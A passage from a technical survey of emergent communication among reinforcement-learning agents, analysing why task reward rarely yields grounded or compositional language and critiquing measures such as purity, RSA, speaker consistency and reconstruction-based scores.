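Cogswell and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out of training every object with certain pairs of values, such as everything both red and solid. They ran each setting 16 times, with four random starts on each of four test sets, and accuracy was much lower throughout. They also separated two changes that the original experiment had combined in its last version, a smaller vocabulary and no memory for the answerer. They mainly studied whether regularly replacing agents with newcomers makes a language more compositional, but they also trained ordinary pairs. For these pairs, removing the answerer's memory made no difference. The small vocabulary without memory still gave the best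 results overall, but for a single pair of agents the vocabulary seems to have mattered more.

### Why equal success earns equal reward

The average reward is 11p − 10, where p is the share of games that the agents win. A pair of agents that wins every game therefore gets an average reward of 1, whether it uses a codebook or a word for each value.

Training also doesn't push agents out of a bad code once it works. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of an agent's action by the reward. If the reward is 1 in every game, the average update is just the average of that gradient over the agent's own choices, which is always zero. Individual updates may still be nonzero, but they don't favor any direction on average.

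In the four-object world, 8 of the 24 codes that give each object its own message are compositional. With 64 objects the proportion becomes tiny. Suppose a speaker has to describe any of the 64 objects in three symbols, each chosen from four. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible messages, so there are 64! (about 1.3 × 10^89) ways to give every object its own. In a compositional code, each place in the message belongs to one attribute and each symbol in that place to one value. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign attributes to places and 4! = 24 ways to assign symbols to the values of each attribute, which makes

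3! × (4!)³ = 6 × 13,824 = 82,944

compositional codes, or about one in 1.5 × 10^84. All the rest earn exactly the same reward.

Training doesn't pick codes at random, because some are much easier for a network to produce than others. If it did, nobody would ever see a compositional code. A very simple speaker for the four-object world might compute each symbol from a weighted sum of the two digits that describe the object, sending 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. This speaker can produce code A but not code B, whose second symbol is 1 only for the red square and the blue circle, because no weighted sum passes the threshold for only those two objects. Of the 24 codes that give each object its own message, it can produce only the 8 compositional ones. If it learns to win every time, its code is therefore certain to be compositional, even though the reward hasn't changed. Adding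 a layer to the network makes all 24 codes possible, though probably not equally likely.

Restrictions on the dialogue can have the same effect, as in the memoryless version of Task and Talk, where the answerer's reply can depend only on the object and the current question. Two replies form 4 × 4 = 16 sequences, and the colour-and-shape task has exactly 16 possible results. Each sequence must therefore stand for one colour and shape, with none left over to reflect the style. If the questioner sends X both in this task and in the colour-and-style task, the reply to X can't depend on style because of the first task or on shape because of the second, so it can depend only on colour.

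The same reasoning applies to Y and Z. Two different tasks can't use the same two questions, because then 16 sequences would have to settle all three attributes, which have 64 combinations. So there are again 82,944 ways for the answerer to reply that let the pair win every game with all 64 objects, and all of them are compositional. This conclusion also holds if the second question depends on the first reply, but the proof is longer.

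If the answerer keeps its memory, the agents have much more freedom in how they use the same four symbols. The questioner can announce the task with its first symbol, and for each task the answerer can then match the 16 sequences to the 16 results in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways.

Kottur and colleagues describe their restrictions as coaxing the agents towards compositional language. For the memoryless version that is an understatement, since agents that always win with every object must use a compositional language. But the proof only covers agents that win with all 64 objects, and these agents trained on only 51. Even an answerer with the right code for familiar objects can misread a new combination. Most of the errors seem to have arisen this way, with the questioner asking for the right attributes and the answerer giving a wrong value, such as the wrong colour. The gap in the proof may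 also help to explain why removing memory did so little for the ordinary pairs that Cogswell and colleagues trained. When whole pairs of values are missing from training, the agents no longer need all 16 sequences and can use the spare ones for something else.

### From one toy world to dialogue in general

Peters and colleagues state the lesson much more broadly in their survey, writing that in general dialogue settings, "grounding does not emerge naturally without specific regularization techniques". They cite only the Task and Talk experiment for this.

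The survey's claim goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment tested one small world with one kind of network, and its conclusion was that a compositional language is only one of several equally good solutions, so agents usually won't find it unless they need it. The survey also generalizes a finding about single symbols to grounding as a whole. The codebook was grounded in a sense, because each sequence of replies picked out one object, but its symbols had no meanings of their own and it couldn't describe anything new.

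The broad version is also hard to refute, because every game limits something, such as the number of symbols, the length of a message or the size of the network, and a defender could call any of these limits regularisation. It is more informative to ask, for each reported success, what besides the reward narrowed the agents' choices, and whether a codebook would have worked just as well.

The closest apparent counterexample is an earlier question-and-answer game, published in 2017, that the same four researchers worked on with Abhishek Das. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) cites it as a case of grounded language emerging without supervision. This game also restricted memory, but for the questioner instead of the answerer. According to Kottur and colleagues, the questioner lost access to its task after the dialogue, before it had to name the values. It could then recover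 the task only from the dialogue, so its questions had to carry information about the task. The codebook questioner in Task and Talk could ask anything, because it still knew the task at the end. Kottur and colleagues find it somewhat unnatural for an agent to remember its task while talking and forget it when answering. They add that the earlier study didn't test the agents on new objects, so it couldn't show whether the words would carry over to new combinations.

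Mordatch and Abbeel's *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2018) is another frequently cited success. Its agents move around a shared space in groups of more than two, and each agent has its own goals. Cogswell and colleagues summarise it as showing that compositional language was more likely when the agents didn't have many more words than things to refer to, which is the same kind of pressure as in Task and Talk. Peters and colleagues point instead to the variety of the tasks, which let agents learn basic concepts in simple situations and recombine them in more complex ones. Without restricting the channel, this variety makes a codebook less useful, because each new situation would need new entries.

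### Guessing faces with noisy words

*Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (Jorge, Kågebäck and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that start from pixels. The asker sees two or four faces from a set of 24, and the answerer sees only the correct one. The asker sends a question word, and the answerer replies yes or no. The asker guesses the face after one question if there are two faces, or after two questions if there are four.

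The yes-or-no answers rule out a codebook of faces. With two question words, the 24 faces fall into at most four groups, according to the answers that each face gets. At best there are six faces in each group. The other face on the asker's screen is then in the same group as the correct one 5 times out of 23, and the asker can only toss a coin. The highest possible success rate is therefore

18/23 + ½ × 5/23 ≈ 89%

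and the trained agents came close to it. With more question words they exceeded it.

But this limit doesn't determine what the words mean. There are about 2.3 trillion ways to sort 24 faces into the four groups with six in each, and all of them get the same reward, even if the faces in a group have nothing in common. Yet when Jorge and colleagues repeated the training twelve times, faces that looked alike tended to get the same answers, though neither the reward nor the yes-or-no rule requires this. This is probably because a network responds in similar ways to similar images. Biases of this sort make the number of possible codes a poor guide to what agents learn.

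The agents didn't simply memorise the faces either. In a version with 202,599 photographs of celebrities, they did about as well on new images as on those they had trained on.

The design also restricted the agents by adding noise to their messages. Much as in the Gumbel-softmax method, the agents sent continuous values during training and discrete words during testing. With too little noise, they encoded extra information in the exact values and lost it when the messages became discrete. Jorge and colleagues therefore raised the noise gradually during training, which worked better than any constant level they tried.

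The meaning of the words is less clear. Based on which faces got a yes, the researchers thought that one question was something like whether the top of the head was very light or very dark. The word could refer to hair colour or to the brightness of a few pixels, and the game rewards both equally.

In games with four faces and two questions, agents did better when the answerer could remember the first round. Jorge and colleagues attribute this to homographs, words that mean one thing in the first round and another in the second, which let agents ask more questions with a small vocabulary. Removing memory would have made the words more consistent but lowered the score, so reward can favour inconsistent words.

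### The fruit and tools game

The strongest challenge to the survey's wording comes from agents that kept their memories. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, one agent receives a fruit and the other receives two tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them ends the game by choosing a tool. Both get a reward of 1 if it is the better tool for that fruit, and 0 otherwise. Which tool is better depends on the properties of all three objects, such as whether the fruit has a pit and whether a tool has a blade. Either agent can be given the fruit, either can go first, and they can talk for up to 20 turns.

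Some tools work better than others for most fruits, so agents that couldn't exchange messages still chose correctly 88.5% of the time. Agents that could exchange messages chose correctly 97.4% of the time, and 95.3% of the time with kinds of fruit they hadn't encountered in training. In 78% of the games with messages, each agent sent at least one message that changed what the other was likely to do next.

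Bouchacourt and Baroni trained classifiers to identify the objects from the conversation alone. The classifiers picked the right fruit 37% of the time, compared with about 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was. For the two tools, they were right 31% and 24% of the time, against baselines of about 9% and 8%. The agents' symbols therefore carried information about the objects, even though the agents kept their memories and were not rewarded for referring to anything.

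Of these four cases, this one probably comes closest to grounding from task reward alone, but the agents were still restricted. They could send only one of ten symbols at a time, too few to give each fruit its own symbol, although two messages together would be enough for a small codebook. The reward also depended on the objects' properties, so information about those properties was worth sending. The classifiers show that messages varied with the objects, but not that any symbol had a fixed meaning such as "has a pit". The results include only training runs that ended with validation accuracy above 85%, so they don't show how often such communication develops.

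Training rewards any signal that helps, whether or not it is a word, so some of the information didn't go through the symbols. Agents that had memory but couldn't send messages learned to use the choice between stopping and continuing as a signal. For example, the agent with the tools might let the game go on if its first tool had a round end, and its partner could take this into account.

The agents also failed to develop a common language. After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni let an agent play against a copy of itself, with one holding the fruit and the other the tools. If both partners had learned the same code, accuracy should have stayed the same. Instead, it fell from 97.4% to 67%, well below what agents achieved with no messages. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's symbols but used different ones itself, and since the two always played together, this had never reduced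 their reward.

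## How can one tell whether agents' words are about what they perceive?

The messages in the fruit and tools game varied with the objects, but this didn't show what any symbol meant. Researchers have developed measures that examine the messages or the agents' internal representations more directly. But a code can score well on most of these measures even if its words aren't about the things in the pictures.

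### Messages that nobody uses

A message can't inform anyone if the listener ignores it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore set two conditions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour compared with a blank one.

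One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's messages m and its own next actions a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

Suppose an agent has two actions and two messages and uses each half the time. If the message always matches the action, speaker consistency (SC) is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they match 80% of the time, SC is 0.19, and if the message and action are unrelated, SC is 0.

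Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with a new random table of payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the table, exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. When each agent had two actions, speaker consistency, a measure of how closely an agent's messages match its own next actions, reached 0.202, and one agent appeared to announce its next move. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, even though the original messages could no longer affect the other agent.

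The correlation arose because the same hidden layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. During training, those layers came to separate situations by the best action, and the messages reflected this separation even when the researchers never trained the message output. When they gave each agent a separate network for messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues measured listening by holding the situation fixed, giving the listener each possible message in turn, and recording how its action probabilities changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In the original games, changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of test rounds with two actions and in 99.9% with eight. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) recommends testing robots that follow language in a similar way, by altering what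 the robot takes from the language and checking whether its behaviour changes.

In a referential game, a listener can't reliably beat guessing unless it uses the message, so success implies both signalling (the messages depend on what the speaker sees) and listening (they change what the listener picks). But a code that reports how bright the corner pixels are would also meet both conditions. Ruling out such a code requires checking what the messages are about.

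### Purity

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used photographs of 463 concepts, such as cats, apples and cars, which psychologists had sorted into 20 categories. The speaker and the listener saw the same two photographs. The speaker knew which was the target and sent a single symbol.

To find out whether the symbols followed the categories, the researchers measured purity. For a single word, this is the share of its uses that fall in its most common category, so a word with 8 uses for animals and 2 for tools has a purity of 0.8. For a whole vocabulary,

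purity = (1/N) · Σ_w max_c n(w, c)

where n(w, c) is the number of times word w goes with category c, and N is the total. Lazaridou and colleagues counted each concept once, under the symbol that the speaker used most often for it.

Purity should be compared with a chance baseline. Suppose there are 10 animals and 10 tools, and one word covers 8 animals and 2 tools while another covers the rest. Purity is 0.8, but assigning the 20 objects to the two words at random, 10 to each, would give 0.59 on average. If every object has its own word, purity and the baseline are both 1.

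| Game | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, generic speaker | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 15% |
| Same photographs, speaker built to compare images feature by feature | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23% |
| Different photographs of the same concepts, comparing speaker | 43 | 100% | 45% | 24% |
| Game mixed with image labelling, comparing speaker | 88 | Full | 70% | 33% |

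The paper mislabels the chance levels for the first two rows as the excess over chance. A speaker with two words has at most two majority categories, so its purity is at most twice the share of the largest category. Any way of sorting the concepts scores at least that share, so chance must be at least half the observed purity. When purity is about 20%, the excess over chance therefore can't be 15 points. The figures fit the rest of the results as chance levels.

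Success was almost the same in every row, while purity ranged from 19% to 70%, so success is a poor indicator of whether words follow human categories. Purity rose by only a few points when the two agents were shown different photographs, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier for "dog", although this should have stopped them from relying on details of one picture.

Mixing in image labelling had a much larger effect. The speaker spent half its training learning conventional names for 100 kinds of object, using the same internal layer as in the game. When the target belonged to one of those kinds, the speaker sent the right name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In a test with new pictures, people who saw the speaker's word chose the right one of two images 68% of the time, even though few of the pictures clearly showed any of the 100 kinds. For example, all ten participants matched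 "dolphin" to a picture of a stretch of sea.

Purity can be misleadingly low or high. A word for round things would cover oranges, plates and wheels, so it would score badly against categories such as fruit and vehicles. A word that tracked green backgrounds would score well against the category of animals if most of the animals stood on grass.

### Agents that agree with each other but not with the pictures

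Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that their agents' symbols captured general properties of objects more than low-level visual ones. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) soon helped to overturn that conclusion in *How agents see things*. They rebuilt both versions of the game and examined how each agent represented the photographs internally.

An agent turns the features of a photograph into its own list of numbers. One can't compare these lists directly with the input, because their lengths differ. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares similarities instead. For each pair of photographs, one calculates how similar they are in the input and how similar they are inside the agent. One then ranks the pairs by similarity in each case and computes the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

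ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. (This form assumes no ties.) A made-up example with three photographs shows how two agents can agree perfectly and both be wrong:

| Pair | Similarity in the input | Inside the speaker | Inside the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A and horse B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Horse A and telephone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
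| Horse B and telephone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The speaker and listener rank the pairs identically, so their correlation is 1. Each has a correlation of −0.5 with the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found a milder form of this. When both agents saw the same photographs, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. In those runs, the two agents' representations had an average correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each agent's had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the speaker's representations. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the speaker's representations.

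The agents' internal representations of photographs of the same concept became less alike. This counts against the innocent explanation that the agents simply merged all dogs because they never had to tell one from another, which should have made the representations more alike.

In the four failed runs, the agents stayed closer to the input, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.42, which led Bouchacourt and Baroni to suggest that agents have to drift from the input to communicate. The game with different photographs doesn't support this. Only 19 runs succeeded, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.37, and the failed runs were no closer to the input, at 0.36 and 0.34.

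Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested trained agents on random numbers instead of image features. The table shows the share of rounds the agents won; guessing would win 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on photographs could therefore communicate about inputs without objects. When the researchers swapped the target and the other input, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. They took this to mean that the speaker was comparing the two inputs, reporting something like "the brighter one", rather than naming either. The inference is reasonable, because a speaker with 40 fixed names would give two random inputs the same name at least 2.5% of the time, and swapping those inputs would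 leave the symbol unchanged.

But agents could win on random numbers even if their code had concepts, just as two English speakers could probably tell random blobs apart by saying which looks more like a dog. The test shows that the code can work without objects, and the avocados make it more plausible that it usually did.

RSA also has the weakness that a low score doesn't prove an agent has lost information. In the world of four objects, colour and shape can each be coded as +1 or −1. If one agent multiplies the colour number by three and another multiplies the shape number by three, both still represent every object's colour and shape exactly, but the RSA correlation between them is only 0.5.

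This is a general problem with RSA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that RSA is sensitive to duplicated and rescaled features that make no difference to the task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that perform the same difficult computation but look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only simple features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses a simple class of networks mathematically and concludes that RSA reliably reflects what they compute only when constraints force them into a unique pattern of similarities. The 0.33 therefore shows that the agents organised the images differently from the input, but not how much they had forgotten.

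### A penalty for drifting from the images

In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues revisited the problem with newer vision networks. The agents' representations again grew closer to each other and further from the images. This happened for all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length that they tried, and with three vision networks.

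Their remedy was to add a penalty to the training loss:

L = (1 − RSA_sl) + (1 − RSA_si) + (1 − RSA_li)

The subscripts stand for speaker and listener, speaker and images, and listener and images. For the averages that Bouchacourt and Baroni reported, 0.98, 0.33 and 0.33, the penalty would be 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.36. Perfect agreement between the agents would reduce it by only 0.02, so they also have to stay close to the images.

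The penalty kept both agents' representations close to the images and raised topographic similarity, a common measure of whether similar inputs get similar messages. But the agents became no better at the game, and they still did better than chance on random noise.

The agents also did no better on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". To tell the images apart, a speaker has to convey how the objects are related. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this result surprising, because the agents' representations now matched the images and their messages looked more structured.

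One likely reason is that the penalty applies to the agents' representations and doesn't directly constrain their messages. A speaker could represent the tree and the car accurately and still send a symbol for the image's overall brightness. Kouwenhoven and colleagues present the penalty as a way to ensure that agents communicate about what the images show, but their results on noise and Winoground don't support so strong a claim.

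### Looking like a human language

A different approach compares the messages with human text. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, let the speaker send sequences of symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The listener had to pick the target out of 128 photographs. To make the messages resemble English, the researchers trained a language model on image captions and penalised the speaker by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

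D = Σ_m q(m | t) · log [ q(m | t) / p(m) ]

Here q(m | t) is the probability that the speaker sends message m for target t, and p(m) is the probability of m under the language model. Suppose the model gives "a red ball" and "a blue ball" a probability of 0.45 each and "ball a red" 0.1. A speaker that always says "a red ball" for red balls has a divergence of ln(1/0.45) = 0.80, and one that always says "ball a red" has a divergence of 2.30. But a speaker that always says "a blue ball" for red balls also has a divergence of 0.80. Havrylov and Titov acknowledged this problem, warning that "red" might not refer to red in the agents' language.

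Another problem with the formula is that it penalizes the speaker for conveying information about the target. Averaged over all targets, the divergence equals the mutual information between messages and targets, plus the divergence of the speaker's overall message frequencies from the language model's. It reaches zero only if the speaker imitates the language model and ignores the picture. To let the listener pick out one of 128 photographs every time, the messages must carry at least log₂ 128 = 7 bits about the target, and every bit adds to the penalty. This may partly explain why success fell from 95.65% without the penalty to 52.51% with it.

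A listener trained on human captions also scored 52.51%, and Havrylov and Titov noted that the penalised language did about as well as natural language. Similar success doesn't show that the words had their English meanings. To tie words to their usual meanings, Havrylov and Titov proposed also training the speaker to write captions, much as Lazaridou and colleagues had taught names to their speaker.

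Without the penalty, some symbols seemed to change meaning with their position in the message. Messages that began with symbol 5747 went with photographs of animals. When the symbol came third, the researchers couldn't find a category that fitted. It may have had no stable meaning there, or it may have had one that people have no name for.

### Measures that don't need a list of human concepts

Nearly all these measures share this limitation, because they need either labels that people have chosen or an image network that people trust. If agents looked at photographs of leaves and their words tracked a faint texture that no language has a word for, those words would be perfectly grounded. But their purity would be low, and so would their RSA score if the trusted network ignored that texture.

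Some recent methods automate the search for meanings but still rely on labelled attributes. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) groups messages by an attribute of the image and looks for positions where the symbol never changes within a group. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in every group. In code B from the world of four objects, this method would reveal that the first symbol gives the colour. It would find nothing for shape, and would reveal what the second symbol tracks only if someone had added "red square or blue circle" as an attribute.

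*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) measures how much more predictable a word becomes to a language model when the context contains the matching item from the environment instead of a different one. In part of that work, the environment consists of written descriptions of what a child is doing, so the measure detects links between one kind of text and another, which Harnad wouldn't have counted as grounding.

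Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, need no concept labels. They train agents on a referential game and record the speaker's message for each photograph. Next they train an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to recreate the photographs from the messages. Finally, they give it messages for new photographs and compare each generated image with the original:

score = (1/N) · Σ s(G(mᵢ), xᵢ)

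where xᵢ is a photograph, mᵢ is its message, G is the generator and s is a measure of similarity. Swapping the words for "red" and "blue" throughout wouldn't affect the score, because the generator learns the code from examples. A code for corner brightness should score poorly, since the generator would have to guess the rest of the picture.

Random symbols scored 0.02, the agents' messages 0.25 and human captions 0.44 with one of the three image networks used to measure similarity, and the order was the same with the other two. The agents' messages therefore contained a fair amount of information about the photographs.

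Omoto and Taniguchi also showed that the listener's accuracy depends on how similar the wrong candidates are to the target. With the same messages and the same listener, it was 98.8% when the 31 wrong candidates were random photographs and 71.4% when they were the photographs most similar to the target. A success rate in a referential game is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the candidates were.

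Their method still relies on trusted networks to judge similarity. DINOv2, which produced the scores above, also supplied the speaker's vision, so the scores may be biased towards features the speaker could detect. The generator had already been trained on human images and captions, and it fills in plausible details that the message doesn't contain. The score also doesn't show which content the messages preserve, such as the kind of object or its position.

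Testing a message against near misses can reveal more about specific content. Denamganaï did this for the models that write English explanations of a language model's internal state. He took a true description of a conversation and changed one or two of its claims to make false rivals. A judge, also a language model, then read the explanation and ranked the descriptions. To allow for descriptions that merely sound more likely, he compared the judge's score with its score when it read an explanation of something else:

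gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

A judge that scored 0.6 with the right explanation and 0.5 with a shuffled one would have a gain of 20%. For one of the two models, methods that used the explanation or the internal state had gains of 58% to 74% when they only had to identify the right conversation. Against the near misses, the judge's gain was 12%. When it read the conversation itself, its gain was at least 92%, so the near misses were easy to reject with the right information.

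This test worked because the conversations determined which descriptions were true, and because the explanations and descriptions were both in English. To apply it to an invented code, someone would first have to decide which differences between pictures count as near misses, and that choice would reintroduce human categories.

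## Which training signals tie a message to what the speaker sees?

How much a message tells us about a picture depends partly on whether the listener has to pick out the target, as in a referential game, or rebuild it, as in a reconstruction game. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, every optimal code for reconstruction groups similar inputs under the same message, but an optimal code for a referential game can group inputs arbitrarily.

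### Rebuilding the target or picking it out

A speaker usually has fewer messages than there are possible inputs, so some inputs must share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues call a protocol semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are more alike, on average, than inputs in general. They treat each input as a list of numbers and measure likeness by distance, which gives the condition

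Σ_m P(m) · Var(X | m) < Var(X)

where X is the input, P(m) is the probability of message m, and Var(X | m) is the variance of the inputs that get that message. This differs from consistency in the sense used so far, because it doesn't require a symbol to keep its meaning across speakers or turns.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, all equally likely, and the speaker has two messages. It can pair the numbers in three ways:

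| Numbers that share a message | Listener's best answers | Mean squared error | Success at picking the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1, 10 with 11 | 0.5 and 10.5 | 0.25 | 5/6 |
| 0 with 10, 1 with 11 | 5 and 6 | 25 | 5/6 |
| 0 with 11, 1 with 10 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 25.25 | 5/6 |

The listener minimizes the squared error by answering with the average of the numbers that share the message. If neighbours share a message, the answer is always off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. In the second row, the answer is always off by 5, so the mean squared error is 25.

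Now suppose the listener sees the target and one of the other three numbers, and has to pick the target. Two times out of three, the wrong number has a different message, so the listener knows which to pick. Otherwise it has to guess at random. Its success rate is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, whichever numbers the speaker pairs. In the paper's version, the wrong candidate can be the same number as the target, which lowers the rate to 3/4 for every pairing.

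The general proof works the same way. It assumes that the error is squared distance, that the listener can learn any mapping from messages to answers, and that at least one protocol available to the speaker is semantically consistent. In reconstruction, the error that remains when the listener gives its best answers equals the left-hand side of the condition above, which is the variance within messages. A speaker that minimises the error therefore also minimises this variance, so its protocol must be semantically consistent too. Such a speaker is in effect solving k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups around their averages.

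In the picking game, the listener rules out every candidate with a different message and guesses among the rest. Its success depends only on how many inputs share each message. With one wrong candidate, the speaker should minimise

Σ_m P(m)²

which is 0.5 if it uses two messages equally often and 0.625 if one of them covers three of the four numbers. The sum doesn't depend on what the inputs are like. A lottery could decide which inputs share a message, and the code would still be optimal as long as the listener learned the result. This helps to explain why the agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni trained on photographs could also win on random numbers.

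Semantic consistency is easy to satisfy. The second pairing passes because its variance within messages, 25, is slightly less than the total variance of 25.25, yet its messages account for only 1% of that total. Only the third pairing fails. The theorem establishes more than semantic consistency, because the optimal code for reconstruction has the lowest variance within messages of all the codes available.

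### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose colour and shape in the four-object world are each coded as 0 or 1, and the speaker can send only one binary symbol. If the symbol gives the colour, the listener can reconstruct the object with a mean squared error of 0.25. If one value of the symbol means "red square or blue circle", like the second symbol of code B, the error is 0.5, the same as with no message. Training on reconstruction therefore penalises this category more than colour, while the two score the same in the picking game.

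With two symbols, however, codes A and B both let the listener rebuild every object perfectly. Each object has its own message, so there is no variance within messages, and training for reconstruction does not favor the code with meaningful parts.

Ben Zion and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which also takes similar messages into account. In its basic form, objects whose messages differ in at most one symbol must be closer to each other, on average, than objects picked at random. Code A passes because the average squared distance between such pairs is 2/3, compared with 1 for random pairs. Code B fails because its average is also 1.

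Reconstruction provably leads to this property too, but only if the listener's answers change gradually as the message changes and are fairly accurate for every input. These conditions are so demanding that no listener can meet both in the world of four objects. To be accurate enough, a listener would have to give answers for the red circle and the blue square that are at least 0.7 apart, but the requirement of gradual change allows less than 0.3. The experiments on spatial meaningfulness were inconclusive.

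### Trained agents

The theorem describes optimal agents, but trained networks are rarely optimal. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore trained pairs of agents on two sets of pictures, one of coloured shapes in random positions and the other of handwritten digits. The speaker sent messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. To measure semantic consistency, they computed the variance of the pictures that shared a message, then did the same after shuffling the pairings of pictures and messages. They also tested how well each pair could pick the target out of 41 pictures. A listener trained to rebuild pictures chose the candidate closest to its reconstruction.

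| Pictures | Trained to | Correct picks | Variance within messages | Variance after shuffling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Rebuild | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes | Pick | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| Digits | Rebuild | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| Digits | Pick | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |

The reduction in variance is a fairer comparison than the variance itself, which also depends on how many messages are in use. In both cases, the reduction was at least twice as large for agents trained to rebuild the input as for agents trained to pick the target. On shapes, the agents trained to pick were about twice as good at picking, although pictures that shared one of their messages had much less in common.

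Still, messages from agents trained to pick were more semantically consistent than shuffled messages. The theorem allows inconsistent codes but doesn't require them. One likely reason for the consistency is that networks tend to respond in similar ways to similar images. Another is that every speaker used an image network that the researchers had first trained to reconstruct pictures and then frozen, so the agents trained to pick also benefited from some training on reconstruction.

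The results contradicted one prediction, that the picking game favours using as many messages as possible. Agents trained to pick used fewer messages than the others, 402 against 2,524 on digits.

### What counts as similar

The argument assumes that inputs close in distance are also close in meaning, as Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge. This does not always hold. If 0, 1, 10 and 11 are house numbers and the even ones are on the north side of the street, someone delivering leaflets to that side needs 0 paired with 10 and 1 with 11, which is the pairing with an error of 25.

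Distance between pixels can be just as misleading for photographs. A photo of a dog on grass may be closer to one of a fox on grass than to one of the same dog on snow. A speaker that minimises pixel error may therefore use its few symbols for the background, because reconstruction ties messages to whatever contributes most to the error. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest measuring distance between features from a pretrained network instead. That would probably match human categories more closely, but it would also build in the categories the network had already learned.

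### Two halves of a code to discover at once

In the games so far, the speaker only had to describe what it saw. Agents that move around a shared world also have to learn how to act, and they may earn some reward without communicating. Their messages are often what economists call cheap talk, meaning that sending a message doesn't reduce the speaker's reward or commit it to anything, and the listener can't check whether the message is true.

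*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes why agents often fail to start communicating. At first the speaker's symbols are random, so the listener does best to ignore them. While the listener ignores them, every symbol earns the speaker the same reward, so the speaker has no reason to stop choosing them at random. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem, since each agent has to discover its half of the code while the other half is missing.

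A slight regularity in the speaker's behaviour may not be enough to get communication started. Say a treasure is in the left tunnel 60% of the time and in the right tunnel otherwise. By chance, the speaker sends symbol 1 for the left tunnel and symbol 2 for the right 55% of the time, and the reverse 45% of the time. The treasure is then on the left with a probability of about 65% after symbol 1 and about 55% after symbol 2. The listener should go left either way, so the symbols don't help it find the treasure more often. Listening helps only if the speaker's symbols match the tunnels more than 60% of the time. Many training methods also reward agents for varied behaviour, to make them explore, and this makes the speaker's choice of symbols more random again.

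Eccles and colleagues tried to break the deadlock with two extra losses, based on the conditions of positive signalling and positive listening that Lowe and colleagues had used for measurement. The signalling loss is

L = −λ · H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

where H(m) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the speaker's messages across all situations, H(m | x) is their entropy within a given situation x, and λ is a weight. The first term encourages the speaker to use all its symbols. The second encourages it to be fairly predictable in each situation, with a target typically half the maximum entropy. Simply maximising the information between messages and situations led to poor solutions.

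The listening loss compares the listener's action probabilities with an estimate of what they would be without messages:

L = −Σ_a | π(a | messages) − π(a | no messages) |

If the listener goes left with probability 0.9 after a message and 0.6 without one, and otherwise goes right, the probabilities of going left and right each change by 0.3. These changes add up to 0.6, and a larger sum lowers the loss.

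In the first test, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum. Without the extra losses, none of 50 training runs did better than agents could do without messages. With the listening loss, 88% of runs did, compared with 98% with the signalling loss and all of them with both. Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent stood to gain from using the channel. The listening loss first made it worthwhile for the speaker to send useful messages, while the signalling loss first made it worthwhile for the listener to pay attention, so either loss alone can get communication started.

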